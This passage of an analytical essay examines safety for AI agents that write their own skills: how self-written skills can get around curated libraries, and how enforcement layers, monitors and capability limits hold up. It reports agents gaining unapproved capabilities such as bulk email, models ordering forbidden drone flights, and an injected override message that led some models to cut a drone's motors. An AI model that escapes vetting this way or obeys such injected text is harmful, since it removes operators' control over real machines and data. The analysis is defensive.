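Handmade tools and skills also need upkeep. Vercel's engineers had to keep patching d0's tools for every unforeseen case. Chu and colleagues point out that people have to re-engineer a handmade robot library for each new type of robot, whereas ROS 2 already runs on many types. Someone also has to make sure the agent can find the right skill. When Han and colleagues chose skills by keyword search, on 20 of the 100 tasks the agent got no skill that could move the robot.

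An agent without a library avoids this work but often has to rewrite code it has written before. OpenRUA's agent wrote new code for controlling the robot's movements in about 96% of attempts on CaP-Bench and LIBERO-PRO, then lost it when the attempt ended. On the multi-step tasks, an average attempt with Opus 5 cost $13.70. If a household robot makes coffee every morning, reusing a saved routine would soon save more money than the routine cost.

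### Raw control with self-written routines

An obvious reply is that OpenRUA's agent, the best example of raw control, writes so much code that it is itself an agent that writes its own skills. In one attempt at opening a drawer, it wrote a small library of functions for moving the arm, working the gripper and reading the joints, then imported that library into its later programs. Voyager does much the same, except that it keeps its functions for the next task.

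Supporters of raw control can accept an agent that saves useful code. They object to making the agent work through a library when it could use the lower interface. They can also question how much saving the code helps. Li and colleagues' JustRUA started from Zhang and colleagues' RoboDojo set-up and changed one feature at a time. A package of changes, including a fuller history and the ability to calculate coordinates in code, raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 29.7 to 50.3. A skill library that the agent wrote itself did not clearly improve on the default design. Each version was run only once, on 111 episodes spread over 42 tasks, so the agent had few chances to reuse what it had saved.

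Self-written skills and raw control are therefore compatible. The important distinction is between skills that can call only vetted primitives and skills that can also use the robot's lowest-level interface.

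## The case that writing new skills reopens the bypass

Critics of self-extension start from this distinction. If new skills can call only vetted primitives, critics doubt that the agent gains much by writing them. If new skills can go lower, critics doubt that the vetting still protects anyone. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. With a curated library, an agent can achieve whatever lies in the library's closure and nothing else.
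2. A new skill either combines operations that the library already contains or uses something beneath them.
3. The closure already includes every combination of the existing operations, so a skill that only combines them leaves it unchanged. If a task was impossible before, it still is.
4. To write a skill that uses something beneath the library, the agent needs access to whatever lies there, and curation was supposed to withhold that access.
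5. A self-extending library therefore either can't fill the gaps in a curated one or gives up the protection that curation offered.

ELEVATE's four-legged robot, for example, got past the limits of its old controller only because its agent could train a new one that moves the joints directly.

### One new skill on a number line

In a small example of the dilemma, an agent starts at 0 on a number line, and its library contains two moves, +3 and −3. It must reach 7 without ever landing on 5. These moves can only take it to multiples of 3, so it can't reach 7 or land on 5. The library is safe but useless for this task. The agent could save three +3 moves as a new skill, +9, but it still couldn't reach either number.

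Now suppose the agent adds the skill +2. The old moves always add up to a multiple of 3, so the new skill must come from beneath the library. The agent can now reach 7 by using +2 twice and +3 once, in any of three orders. Going through 2 and 4 is safe, but the other two orders pass through 5, which breaks the rule. A reviewer who sees only the list of moves can't tell whether the agent will keep to the rule.

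An agent with raw control, which here means any whole-number move from −3 to +3, makes a useful comparison.

| Available moves | Positions within reach | Fewest moves to 7 | Fewest moves to 1 | Can it land on 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3 | Multiples of 3 | Impossible | Impossible | No |
| +3, −3, +2 | Every whole number | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Anything from −3 to +3 | Every whole number | 3 | 1 | Yes |

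With one new skill, the library reaches every position that raw control reaches, including the forbidden one. Raw control is no faster at reaching 7, since two moves of at most 3 can't get that far. It reaches 1 in a single move, but the library has to take a detour, such as going to 2, then 4, then back to 1. This illustrates the critics' complaint that the agent has the reach of raw control and is only slower in some places.

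Making +2 refuse to run when it would land on 5 blocks the move from 3, but the agent can still go to 2 and then use the old +3 to reach 5. People vetted +3 when the agent could stand only on multiples of 3, where the move was harmless. The new skill lets the agent reach positions they never considered, so their approval of +3 is out of date. Keeping the agent off 5 now requires a check on every move, old or new.

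### Three ways around the vetting

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) describes a workplace example of the problem, under the name "capability creep". A customer service agent writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, an ability its designers never meant it to have. Roitman does not say how the agent manages this. It could do so in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

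#### A language with more access than the library

Suppose the vetted library has no email function, but the agent writes its skills in Python on a computer with a network connection. The agent can still send email using the mail functions that come with Python, because people vetted the library but didn't restrict the rest of the language.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes the general form of this problem, using a list of approved tools that includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An agent that calls only approved tools passes a check on the tools' names. But the agent can give the interpreter a program that nobody approved, and the check treats that program as ordinary data. A solver or spreadsheet creates the same gap if it is powerful enough to run programs.

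Designers can do a lot to restrict this route. Code as Policies, for example, screens each program before running it. *SkillForge* (2026), which describes a self-improving agent for cloud technical support, goes further and leaves scripts out of its skills. The skills consist of instructions and reference documents, and they can use only system tools that people have defined and verified in advance. The agents that revise the skills work through a virtual file system and can't run arbitrary code. A human engineer also decides whether to send each of the support agent's replies to customers.

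#### Harmless skills that do harm together

Suppose the language offers only the vetted functions, including one that lists the company's customers and one that sends a single reply. A customer service agent could reasonably need both. If it writes a loop that sends a reply to everyone on the list, it has built a bulk-email skill using only approved functions.

As a safeguard, Roitman proposes letting the agent write skills only with tools from its approved set, on the grounds that such skills can't exceed its original scope. This is true if "scope" means everything the agent can do by combining those tools, but the loop is a counterexample if it means what the designers had in mind. The safeguard addresses the problem of an overly powerful language, but it can't stop an agent from combining its approved tools in unwelcome ways.

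Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the problem in mathematical form. An agent starts with a set of capabilities *A*, and rules specify which capabilities together produce others. The closure cl(*A*) is the smallest set that contains *A* and everything the rules can produce from it. *A* counts as safe if its closure contains nothing from a forbidden set *F*. Spera proves that two sets can each be safe while their union isn't:

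cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅ and cl(*B*) ∩ *F* = ∅, but cl(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *F* ≠ ∅

Three capabilities are enough for the proof. In the email case, *A* would contain only listing customers and *B* only sending a reply. One rule would combine those two capabilities into bulk email, so only the union of *A* and *B* triggers it. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades.

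Such joint dependencies, where a step needs several earlier results at once, are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of multi-tool tasks, using 900 records from two public benchmarks, though this figure doesn't measure how often a combination does harm.

#### Review of the list but not the closure

Reviewers might check every skill an agent writes and still miss the problem if they check each one separately. A library of 20 skills contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If the agent adds 40 skills, reviewers have only 40 more to read, but the library now contains 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. On the number line, even checking each group isn't enough, because the order of the moves determines whether they are safe.

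Li makes the same point about the whole life of a skill. The system may be vulnerable when a skill enters the library or much later, when the agent combines it with others. Li concludes that a system that automatically creates, changes and combines skills must also audit those operations automatically.

Approval can also go out of date when the agent revises a skill. In *LACUNA* (2026), a design in which skills are functions in a typed programming language, an agent can write a new function with the same name, inputs and outputs as an old one, and later calls use the new version. This is a convenient way to fix mistakes, but a reviewer who approved the old version may not have approved the new one.

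Jiang and colleagues describe agents that misuse a legitimate, privileged skill after reading a web page or document containing hostile instructions. Inspecting the skill would not reveal the problem, since nothing in it has changed. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests whether self-written skills do harm in later tasks, using skills that agents wrote after earlier successes.

### The 1976 theorem on leaking rights

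A program might review the combinations that people can't, but a well-known theorem limits what such a program can do. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. The table has a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing a party might use, such as a file. Each cell lists the party's rights over that thing, such as "read" or "own".

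A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a series of basic operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a row or column. In one of the paper's examples, a program called Sam creates a file named Data and becomes its owner. Owners may give others access, and Sam gives another program, Joe, the right to read the file.

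In the paper's terms, a right *leaks* when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. A leak isn't always bad; Sam, for example, meant to share the file. To check whether sharing is risky, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted parties such as Sam from the table and asking whether the others could pass the right on. The general question is whether any sequence of commands, however long, could leak a given right from a given starting table.

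They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly in every case. Their proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the matrix represents a square of the tape, and rights represent the symbols on it and the machine's current state. Each command carries out one kind of step, and a command adds a row when the machine moves past the tape it has used so far. One right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state. A procedure that could always determine whether a right will leak could therefore determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, and no procedure can do that.

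Harrison and colleagues also showed that even a separate procedure for each system would not always work. They could specify one fixed set of commands for which no procedure gives the right answer for every starting table.

This result depends on the ability to create new rows or columns. Without it, the table has a fixed size and a program could in principle work through all its possible states, though the time needed probably grows exponentially with the table's size. Critics can see a parallel with skill libraries, since an agent that writes skills also keeps creating things its designers didn't list.

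### What undecidability means for a skill library

The parallel is loose because a new skill usually runs with its agent's existing permissions, not as a new party with its own rights. More importantly, an agent can raise undecidable questions without adding any skills to its function library. If it can write programs with loops and unlimited memory, no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually call a particular function.

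Undecidability is a problem for verifying programmable agents in general, including those with curated libraries, so it gives little reason to single out self-extension. In their proofs, Franco and Gershenson suppose that a program can label every agent safe or unsafe, then construct an agent that runs this program on itself. The agent requests something dangerous if the label is "safe" and behaves harmlessly if it is "unsafe", so the label is wrong either way. The construction doesn't depend on storing skills for later.

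Real agents have limited time and memory, which makes some of these questions decidable. But Franco and Gershenson find that the general method for deciding them is to simulate the agent, which quickly becomes impractical. Time limits also create loopholes. If a check counts a program as dangerous only when it does harm within a certain number of steps, a copy of a dangerous program that wastes enough time first will pass.

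*Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion. It argues that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance and that fixed permissions fail "catastrophically" for agents. The first claim goes too far, because a procedure that can't handle every possible agent may still handle the one a company wants to use. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their own theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They compared it to the result that no procedure can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings. People can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language has no such sentences.

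Fixed permissions also don't depend on predicting what an agent will do. As Roitman puts it, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." Permissions are much less help when the agent needs to send some emails and not others. Critics of fixed permissions have a point here, since hostile text can lead an agent to use its legitimate access against its owner.

Researchers soon found permission systems whose security a program can check. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation, but they considered these systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, says that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more useful case in the same year. Deciding whether their system is secure takes time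 proportional to its size. Minsky and then Sandhu developed further models to find the boundary between systems that a program can check and those it can't.

The number line is an even easier case. When an agent can move in both directions, it can reach exactly the multiples of the largest number that divides all its moves. That number is 3 for the original library and 1 once the agent adds +2. A program could work this out immediately and reject the new skill before the agent used it.

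Spera's model allows a similar check for capabilities. After each proposed addition, a program recalculates the closure and rejects the addition if the closure now contains something forbidden. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the model, so the check could run every time an agent writes a skill. Spera, whose company has applied for a patent on the method, sees this as a practical basis for auditing agents. It has two important limits:

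- The rules have to be complete. The check finds the bulk-email loop only if someone has already recorded that listing customers and sending replies together produce bulk email. Foreseeing such combinations is the hard part, and the method assumes that people have done it.
- The check asks whether the agent could reach something forbidden, and ignores whether it could easily avoid it. On the number line it would reject +2 because 5 comes within reach, although there is a safe route to 7. For a useful skill that carries some risk, this may be too strict.

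Some strictness may be unavoidable. Franco and Gershenson prove that no automatic guard can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour while letting all others through. A guard can still block all the dangerous programs if it also blocks some harmless ones. Similarly, the 1976 theorem rules out a universal checker for any library an agent might write, but designers can restrict the skills until a checker works, which means losing some useful ones.

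### Where the dilemma is too strong

Combining actions adds nothing to what an agent can achieve in principle, but in practice agents have limited turns and make mistakes. An agent with only +3 and −3 needs 100 correct moves to reach 300, so it will fail if its budget is 20. With a saved skill that adds 30, it needs only ten. The skill leaves the closure unchanged but brings 300 within the budget. Voyager's skill library had the same benefit, helping the agent make a diamond pickaxe in fewer rounds. Saved skills won't always match freer control, since an agent that must run whole skills can miss better ways of doing a task.

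The same benefit applies to harmful combinations, since an agent can run a saved bulk-email loop in a single call. New skills that stay inside the old closure add no new kinds of harm, but they can still make the existing kinds easier and more frequent.

An agent can often be given partial access beneath the library, though the other half of the dilemma treats that access as all or nothing. A curated library might leave out force readings like those that helped FORCA's robot, but letting the agent read a sensor doesn't by itself let it send any new command to the motors. An agent could also describe a missing primitive and leave people to write or approve it. It would gain the ability without holding the access needed to create it, but it would have to wait for them.

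Designers can also limit what the agent writes. In *LACUNA*, a skill for reviewing a code change must take a change as its input and return a review. The agent may write the steps in between, and the compiler checks the form of the input and output before the code runs. This check doesn't control what the steps do, so the designers also have to restrict which functions they can call. Jiang and colleagues propose increasing a skill's freedom gradually. A skill would first run with approval for each action or inside a restricted environment. After it had worked reliably several times, it could run by itself, but a single safety violation would send it back. The surrounding software would have to control these promotions so that a skill couldn't gain more freedom through its own description.

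These arrangements show that an agent can extend its abilities without getting raw control, but not that the extension will be small. On the number line, the agent received one fixed move, far less than raw control offers, and still gained every position that raw control can reach. The amount of access is therefore a poor guide to how much the closure will grow. If nobody can calculate the new closure, approving a new skill isn't enough, and any firm limit has to apply to the agent's actions as it carries them out.

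## The case for enforcing limits beneath the library

Supporters of an enforcement layer beneath the library would let an agent write any skill. The layer checks what each command would do, so it doesn't matter who wrote the skill or whether anyone has reviewed it.

On the number line, the layer could be one rule that blocks any move ending on 5. The agent keeps its new +2 skill and the safe route to 7, and nobody has to reconsider +3. If the agent goes to 3 first, the rule blocks the short route through 5, so the agent needs four more moves to reach 7 instead of two. The critics' dilemma doesn't hold here, since the agent can reach the positions it needed but not the forbidden one. Limits are harder to enforce on real machines, mostly because "ending on 5" is much easier to check than the things people worry about.

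### Checking every command

The underlying principle is *complete mediation*, one of the design principles for secure computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Approving a skill when the agent stores it and trusting it afterwards relies on an earlier check in the same way.

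Complete mediation fails if the agent has any route to the machine that bypasses the check. OpenRUA's agent could send messages straight to the robot through ROS 2, so a check built into ready-made arm functions would not have applied to those commands. The check would have to sit between ROS 2 and the motors, preferably on a computer the agent can't log in to. Likewise, an office agent can bypass a limit inside its email tool if its shell can open a network connection.

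DroneServer comes close to this design. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes it as a server that gives language models 98 tools for flying drones and treats the model as an "untrusted commander". Every tool call goes through the same sequence of checks. The server confirms who is calling, checks the aircraft's state, assesses how dangerous the command is and whether this caller may give it, and limits how often the caller can make calls. It then compares the command with limits on altitude, speed and location. If the checking code fails, the server blocks the command. The server attaches the checks to each tool when it registers the tool, so a tool can't skip them.

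The models in these tests called tools directly and did not build up skills of their own. The checks would work the same way on a self-written program that called the tools, however it combined them, but not on an agent that could log in to the server and edit its code.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that can do only two things: watch a program's steps, and halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor sees a single run, up to the present moment. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at some definite point in a single run, after which nothing can put it right. Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*. If σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first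 i steps and τ is any continuation, the condition is:

if σ breaks the rule, then there is some i for which σ[..i] followed by τ breaks it, whatever τ is

"Never land on 5" meets the condition, but "turn the stove off eventually" doesn't, because the robot could always turn the stove off later. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the violation definite, but a monitor that can only halt the robot still can't enforce the rule, because halting the robot at the deadline leaves the stove on. A rule must be a safety property for such a monitor to enforce it, but the monitor can't enforce every safety property.

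Limits on information flow fail the condition because the monitor sees only one run, and a leak may be visible only across several. Suppose an office agent may read the sales figures and fetch a public weather page. It fetches the page at nine o'clock if sales rose and at ten if they fell, so whoever runs the weather site learns which way sales went. Each run contains one ordinary weather request, and the monitor would have to compare the two runs to find the leak.

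A monitor can still prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This rule is a safety property and stops the weather trick, but it also stops the agent from looking anything up online for the rest of the session. People often have to choose between a rule that a monitor can enforce and the rule they want.

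Many enforcement layers can do more than halt execution. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that a monitor that can also drop or insert commands can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to halting can't. It still can't compare the current run with runs that never happened.

A layer that checks movements also can't distinguish them by purpose. It could stop the kitchen robot from lighting the stove by refusing any movement that pushes on the knob. But if the family wants the stove on for coffee and not for drying a wet towel, this doesn't help, because the knob moves the same way in both cases. Ramos Silva and Burke accept that their server can refuse dangerous commands it can characterise, but can't guarantee the commander's intent.

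Whatever its purpose, an action can be dangerous because of the objects involved. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a collision-free path may still end with an electronic device in water. To catch this, a check has to identify both the device and the water and determine that the combination is dangerous, which takes time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, contrasts filters that do a quick geometric calculation for each command with systems that reason about meaning roughly once a second. The filters are fast enough to keep up with a moving arm, but they use only shapes and distances.

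### A speed limit that depends on distance

The best-known fast filter uses a *control barrier function*, a measure of how far the robot is from breaking a rule, together with a limit on how quickly it may use up that distance. For a robot approaching a wall, let *h* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed towards it. Moving towards the wall reduces the distance, so *h* changes at a rate of −*v*. The filter requires

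rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*, which means *v* ≤ α*h*

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away. If a skill asks for 0.5 metres per second at that distance, the filter sends 0.2 to the motors. If the skill asks for 0.1, or for movement away from the wall, the filter leaves the command alone.

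Even a skill that always commands full speed can't make the robot reach the wall. A robot that starts 1 metre away and always moves at the limit has 37 centimetres left after one second, 14 after two and 5 after three. The distance follows the curve *h*₀e^(−α*t*), where *h*₀ is the starting distance, and never reaches zero.

The calculation is the same whether the command comes from a vetted function, a program the agent wrote a minute ago or a neural network like those ELEVATE trains. For learned controllers, this is a considerable advantage over reviewing skills, because nobody can usefully read a neural network.

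The limit works only if the robot can brake as fast as the formula requires. Following it exactly means decelerating at α*v*. With α at 1 per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second has to brake at 1 metre per second squared. With α at 10, the robot may be moving at that speed only 10 centimetres from the wall, and it has to brake at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling object. A higher α lets the robot work faster near obstacles but leaves less margin for a heavy arm or a late sensor reading.

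*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, beneath an end-to-end policy. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and other software locates it. AEGIS encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in imaginary ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as *h*. Twenty times a second, it finds the permitted command closest to the policy's command, which takes about a third of a millisecond. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, as long as the software has found the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects.

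In simulation, the policy avoided obstacles in 17.1% of episodes without the filter and 68.9% with it, so even with the filter it hit them in nearly a third of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to perception errors, such as picking out the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

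### Handing code only what it needs

On a computer, an enforcement layer can also control which resources code can refer to. In most programming languages, a program can name any file or network address, and the operating system decides whether the user running the program has permission to use it. Under the *object-capability* approach, which Mark Miller set out in the thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to it. The code must start with that reference, create the resource itself, or receive the reference from other code that already has it. A skill that has no reference to the network therefore cannot use it.

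Enforcing limits beneath the library stops an agent from using Python's built-in mail functions to write a bulk-email skill. It can also help prevent harmful combinations of approved functions, because designers can give a skill narrower access to a resource. For example, they could give a customer service skill an object that replies once to the customer whose request is open, instead of a function that emails any address. The skill could still list all the company's customers, but it couldn't use the list to email them all.

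Designers have to consider more than the references a skill holds. Miller distinguishes permission, which is what code can use directly, from authority, which includes everything it can bring about through other code. A skill without direct network access may still be able to send data out by putting it in the search terms it passes to a web-search skill.

Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* shows this approach in a current product. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, lets developers run the scripts inside an agent's skills. Each script receives the skill's own files, the agent's workspace, a set of tools and a place for output. It can call only the tools the developer gave the runner. When the developer shares the workspace, the script can read it but not change it. Network access, tools and write permission are all off until the developer turns them on, and by default a script has 30 seconds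 to finish. Anything it writes to its output folder goes back to the model without altering the workspace.

Cloudflare still labels the runner experimental, and how well it protects depends on the developer's choices. A developer who hands over one very broad tool would lose most of the benefit. The limits also cover only the script, not a skill's written instructions, which the agent carries out with its own tools.

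Operating systems offer a precedent for letting people extend a system without bypassing it. Some network software uses DPDK to bypass the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and control the network card directly. XDP instead lets people load small programs into the kernel after a verifier has checked that they will stay within their permitted memory and finish running. In the 2018 paper that presented XDP, Toke Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues measured how many unwanted packets a single processor core could discard per second. The figures were 24 million for XDP, 43.5 million for DPDK and 4.8 million for Linux's ordinary packet filtering at its fastest. Checked extensions were therefore a little over half as fast as raw control and five times as fast as the standard system. But the verifier is complicated, and mistakes in it are serious because the programs it approves run inside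 the kernel. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in how it tracked 32-bit numbers to take full control of an Ubuntu machine. In 2023, Google's security researchers found another error that could let a program read and write kernel memory at will. Many versions of Linux now stop ordinary users from loading programs into the kernel this way.

### What enforcement has achieved

The clearest result comes from DroneServer. Ramos Silva and Burke told eleven models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside its permitted zone. They ran five trials per model with each of two autopilot systems, 110 in all. The model declined in 48 trials and gave the order in the other 62, but the server blocked it each time, so no drone left the zone. Across more than 80,000 calls in the wider experiments, the checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, compared with hundreds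 of milliseconds for a typical call's round trip to the server.

A 50-kilometre flight is an easy violation to spot. A harder test used a message that claimed to override the safety rules and told the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The altitude limit held every time. When a model tried to cut the motors, the server returned an explanation of the consequences and a code that the model had to send back as confirmation. Some models sent it back, and the motors stopped. The confirmation step caught accidents and invented codes, as intended, but it couldn't stop a model that followed the procedure.

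Results on robot arms are less clear, partly because the best systems combine enforcement with help for the agent. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent household tasks with an obstacle it must not touch, such as moving a carton of juice past a wine bottle. The prompt stated the rule and the agent mentioned the bottle in its reasoning, but it still drove the arm through the bottle. Agents with a skill library but no other protection disturbed the obstacle in 56.2% of episodes with GPT-5.5 and 65.6% with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

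SafeHarness requires the agent to propose a route as a series of points before the arm moves. Software outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it is holding, would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The agent must plan again until the software accepts a route. When an obstacle stands next to an object, a second component chooses which side to grasp the object from.

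With this system, GPT-6 Astra left obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of simulated episodes. The end-to-end policy that Hu and colleagues used did so in 17.1% of episodes on its own and 68.9% with AEGIS. GPT-6 Astra also completed 81.2% of tasks, more than the policy did with or without AEGIS. On a physical arm, GPT-5.5 avoided the obstacles in 82.5% of trials with SafeHarness and 45.0% without it.

This supports the idea that constraints need to be built into the way an agent acts, since stating them in a prompt did little. It is weaker evidence for enforcing them beneath the library. The route check is part of planning, and it doesn't cover the end of the movement, when the gripper lowers to grasp or release something. The experiments also didn't separate the effect of rejecting bad routes from the effect of making the agent plan routes at all.

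LEASH is meant to detect hazards that depend on what objects are as well as where they are. Before a task starts, before each action and before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, a small, fast model uses camera images to score how safe the next step is, and the system blocks the step if the score is too low. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 92 simulated tasks, three times each. They counted likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over somebody's hand was a failure even if the knife stayed in the gripper. "Safe success" means finishing an acceptable task, or stopping a dangerous one, without any harm.

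| Model controlling the robot | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

LEASH added less than 2% to the average task time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models Zhu and colleagues timed. The gates accounted for less than 1% of the cost.

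The gates were only partly responsible for the lower harm rates. LEASH also gives the controlling model a written safety policy with 13 rules, which the models in the comparison runs didn't get. The first gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra refused the rest itself. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, often ignored the policy, and at least 25 of its unsafe actions got past the gate that reviews each action. Some of its remaining harm came from clumsy movement. LEASH didn't bring all four models down to about the same level of harm, which a layer that worked regardless of the agent would have done.

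### Wrong rules and wrong readings

An enforcement layer applies the rules people wrote, including the bad ones. DroneServer's tool for cutting the motors required confirmation, but its emergency-stop tool had a mode that cut them without it. Ramos Silva and Burke closed the gap after a model used it. They also report that five times during development, confusion between height above sea level and height above the take-off point turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

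People still have to think of each rule, just as they have to record each dangerous combination for Spera's closure check. A layer beneath the library reduces that work, because one rule about an outcome covers every sequence of commands that would lead to it. For example, a rule that the stove's knob must not turn covers pushing it, pulling it and knocking it with a frying pan, but it doesn't prevent a fire started with matches.

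A correct rule can also fail because the layer has wrong information about the world. Suppose a sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 5 centimetres. With α at 1 per second, the filter still permits 5 centimetres per second when the robot touches the wall. At one point DroneServer's software read the remaining battery charge as a fraction and was set to trigger an emergency landing at 0.10, but the autopilot supplied a percentage such as 77. An almost empty battery would never have triggered the landing, and the developers had to convert the reading. Attackers can also cause such errors. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes how false or jammed sensor signals can make a machine misjudge its surroundings or leave it unable to sense them.

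Designers can prepare for some of this. When DroneServer loses track of an aircraft's state, it still accepts commands to land, hold position or return, but rejects commands to take off or start a new mission until the readings come back. For the wall, designers could subtract 5 centimetres from every distance measurement. The robot would then stay clear even with the faulty sensor, but it could no longer reach anything within 5 centimetres of the wall when the sensor was right.

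### Blocking legitimate work

Enforced limits, including safety margins like this one, can block harmless work. SafeHarness's 12-centimetre rule would reject any route between two obstacles less than 24 centimetres apart, however carefully the robot moved, unless the arm went over the top. In software, the 2026 paper *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* reports a 1.6% rate of wrongly blocked work over 250 runs of harmless tasks. That is low enough for many uses, but an agent that does hundreds of jobs a day would have harmless work blocked every day.

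Xu and colleagues also object that a filter can veto or adjust a command but can't produce a better plan, so the robot may stay safe but get stuck. AEGIS raised the policy's overall success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot no longer knocked over things that then got in its way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

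An agent that writes and revises its own programs can handle a refusal better than a fixed policy, because it can try something else. SafeHarness and LEASH both return control to the agent after blocking a step, but this doesn't always work. In tasks where the robot had to remember something from an earlier instruction, such as an allergy, GPT-6 Astra did no harm either way, but its safe successes fell from 30 of 45 runs without LEASH to 22 with it. In one DroneServer trial, a small model asked to visit the nearest hospital drew and activated a boundary around its destination. After that, it couldn't get any command accepted that would have brought the drone home.

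### What vetting skills still adds

If the layer worked perfectly, people could in principle stop reviewing skills for safety. The measured layers let some harm through, so it matters how often a skill attempts something dangerous. If a check catches 95% of dangerous actions, an agent that attempts 100 of them will get about five through, while one that attempts two will usually get none through. Zhu and colleagues found something like this with LEASH, where the strong models did well mainly because they rarely proposed anything dangerous.

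Bad skills can make an agent attempt more than it would without them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with an obstacle close to the target, GPT-6 Astra left the obstacle undisturbed in 50.6% of episodes without skills but only 19.4% with them. The stored skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent repeated them instead of reasoning about the new scene. A reviewer who asked where each skill had been tested might have noticed the mismatch before the robot did any damage.

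Skills can also affect whether an agent falls for an attack that uses only permitted actions. *SkillHarness*, a 2026 paper on safer skills for agents that use computers, includes tests on WASP, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded 20% of the time against the default agent, 2.5% when it had skills learned with the paper's method, and between 67.5% and 77.5% when it had skills from an older method. All these agents worked on the same websites, so the difference came from what the skills led them to do.

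Some harmful actions don't break any limit that a layer beneath the skill library could enforce. A company can limit its customer service agent to twenty emails an hour and be confident that it won't send more. But someone still needs to read the skill that writes the emails, in case the agent has started promising every customer a refund.

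## What combinations of existing skills can and cannot achieve

In reinforcement learning theory, combining existing skills affects only how quickly an agent finds things. It can change what the agent finds in a reasonable time, but not what it could achieve in principle. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, and their question is very similar to the one behind the critics' dilemma, which rests on the critics' claim that an agent that only combines its existing skills can't do anything it couldn't do before.

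### Skills as options

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a given state takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and moves to a new state, where it acts again. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ, such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The theory assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Such a system is called a Markov decision process.

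*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added skills to this theory under the name *options*. An option, written (*I*, π, β), has the first three parts of a skill as Jiang and colleagues define it. *I* is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, π is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can compare "turn the wrist" with "open the door" in the same calculation.

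The calculation needs two predictions for each option *o* and starting state *s*. The first, *r*(*s*, *o*), is the discounted reward the agent can expect while the option runs. The other, *p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*), is the probability that the option ends in state *s′*, reduced by a factor of γ for each step it takes. If γ is 0.9 and an option always reaches *s′* in three steps, *p* is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The best value an agent can get by choosing only from a set of options *O* then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of others:

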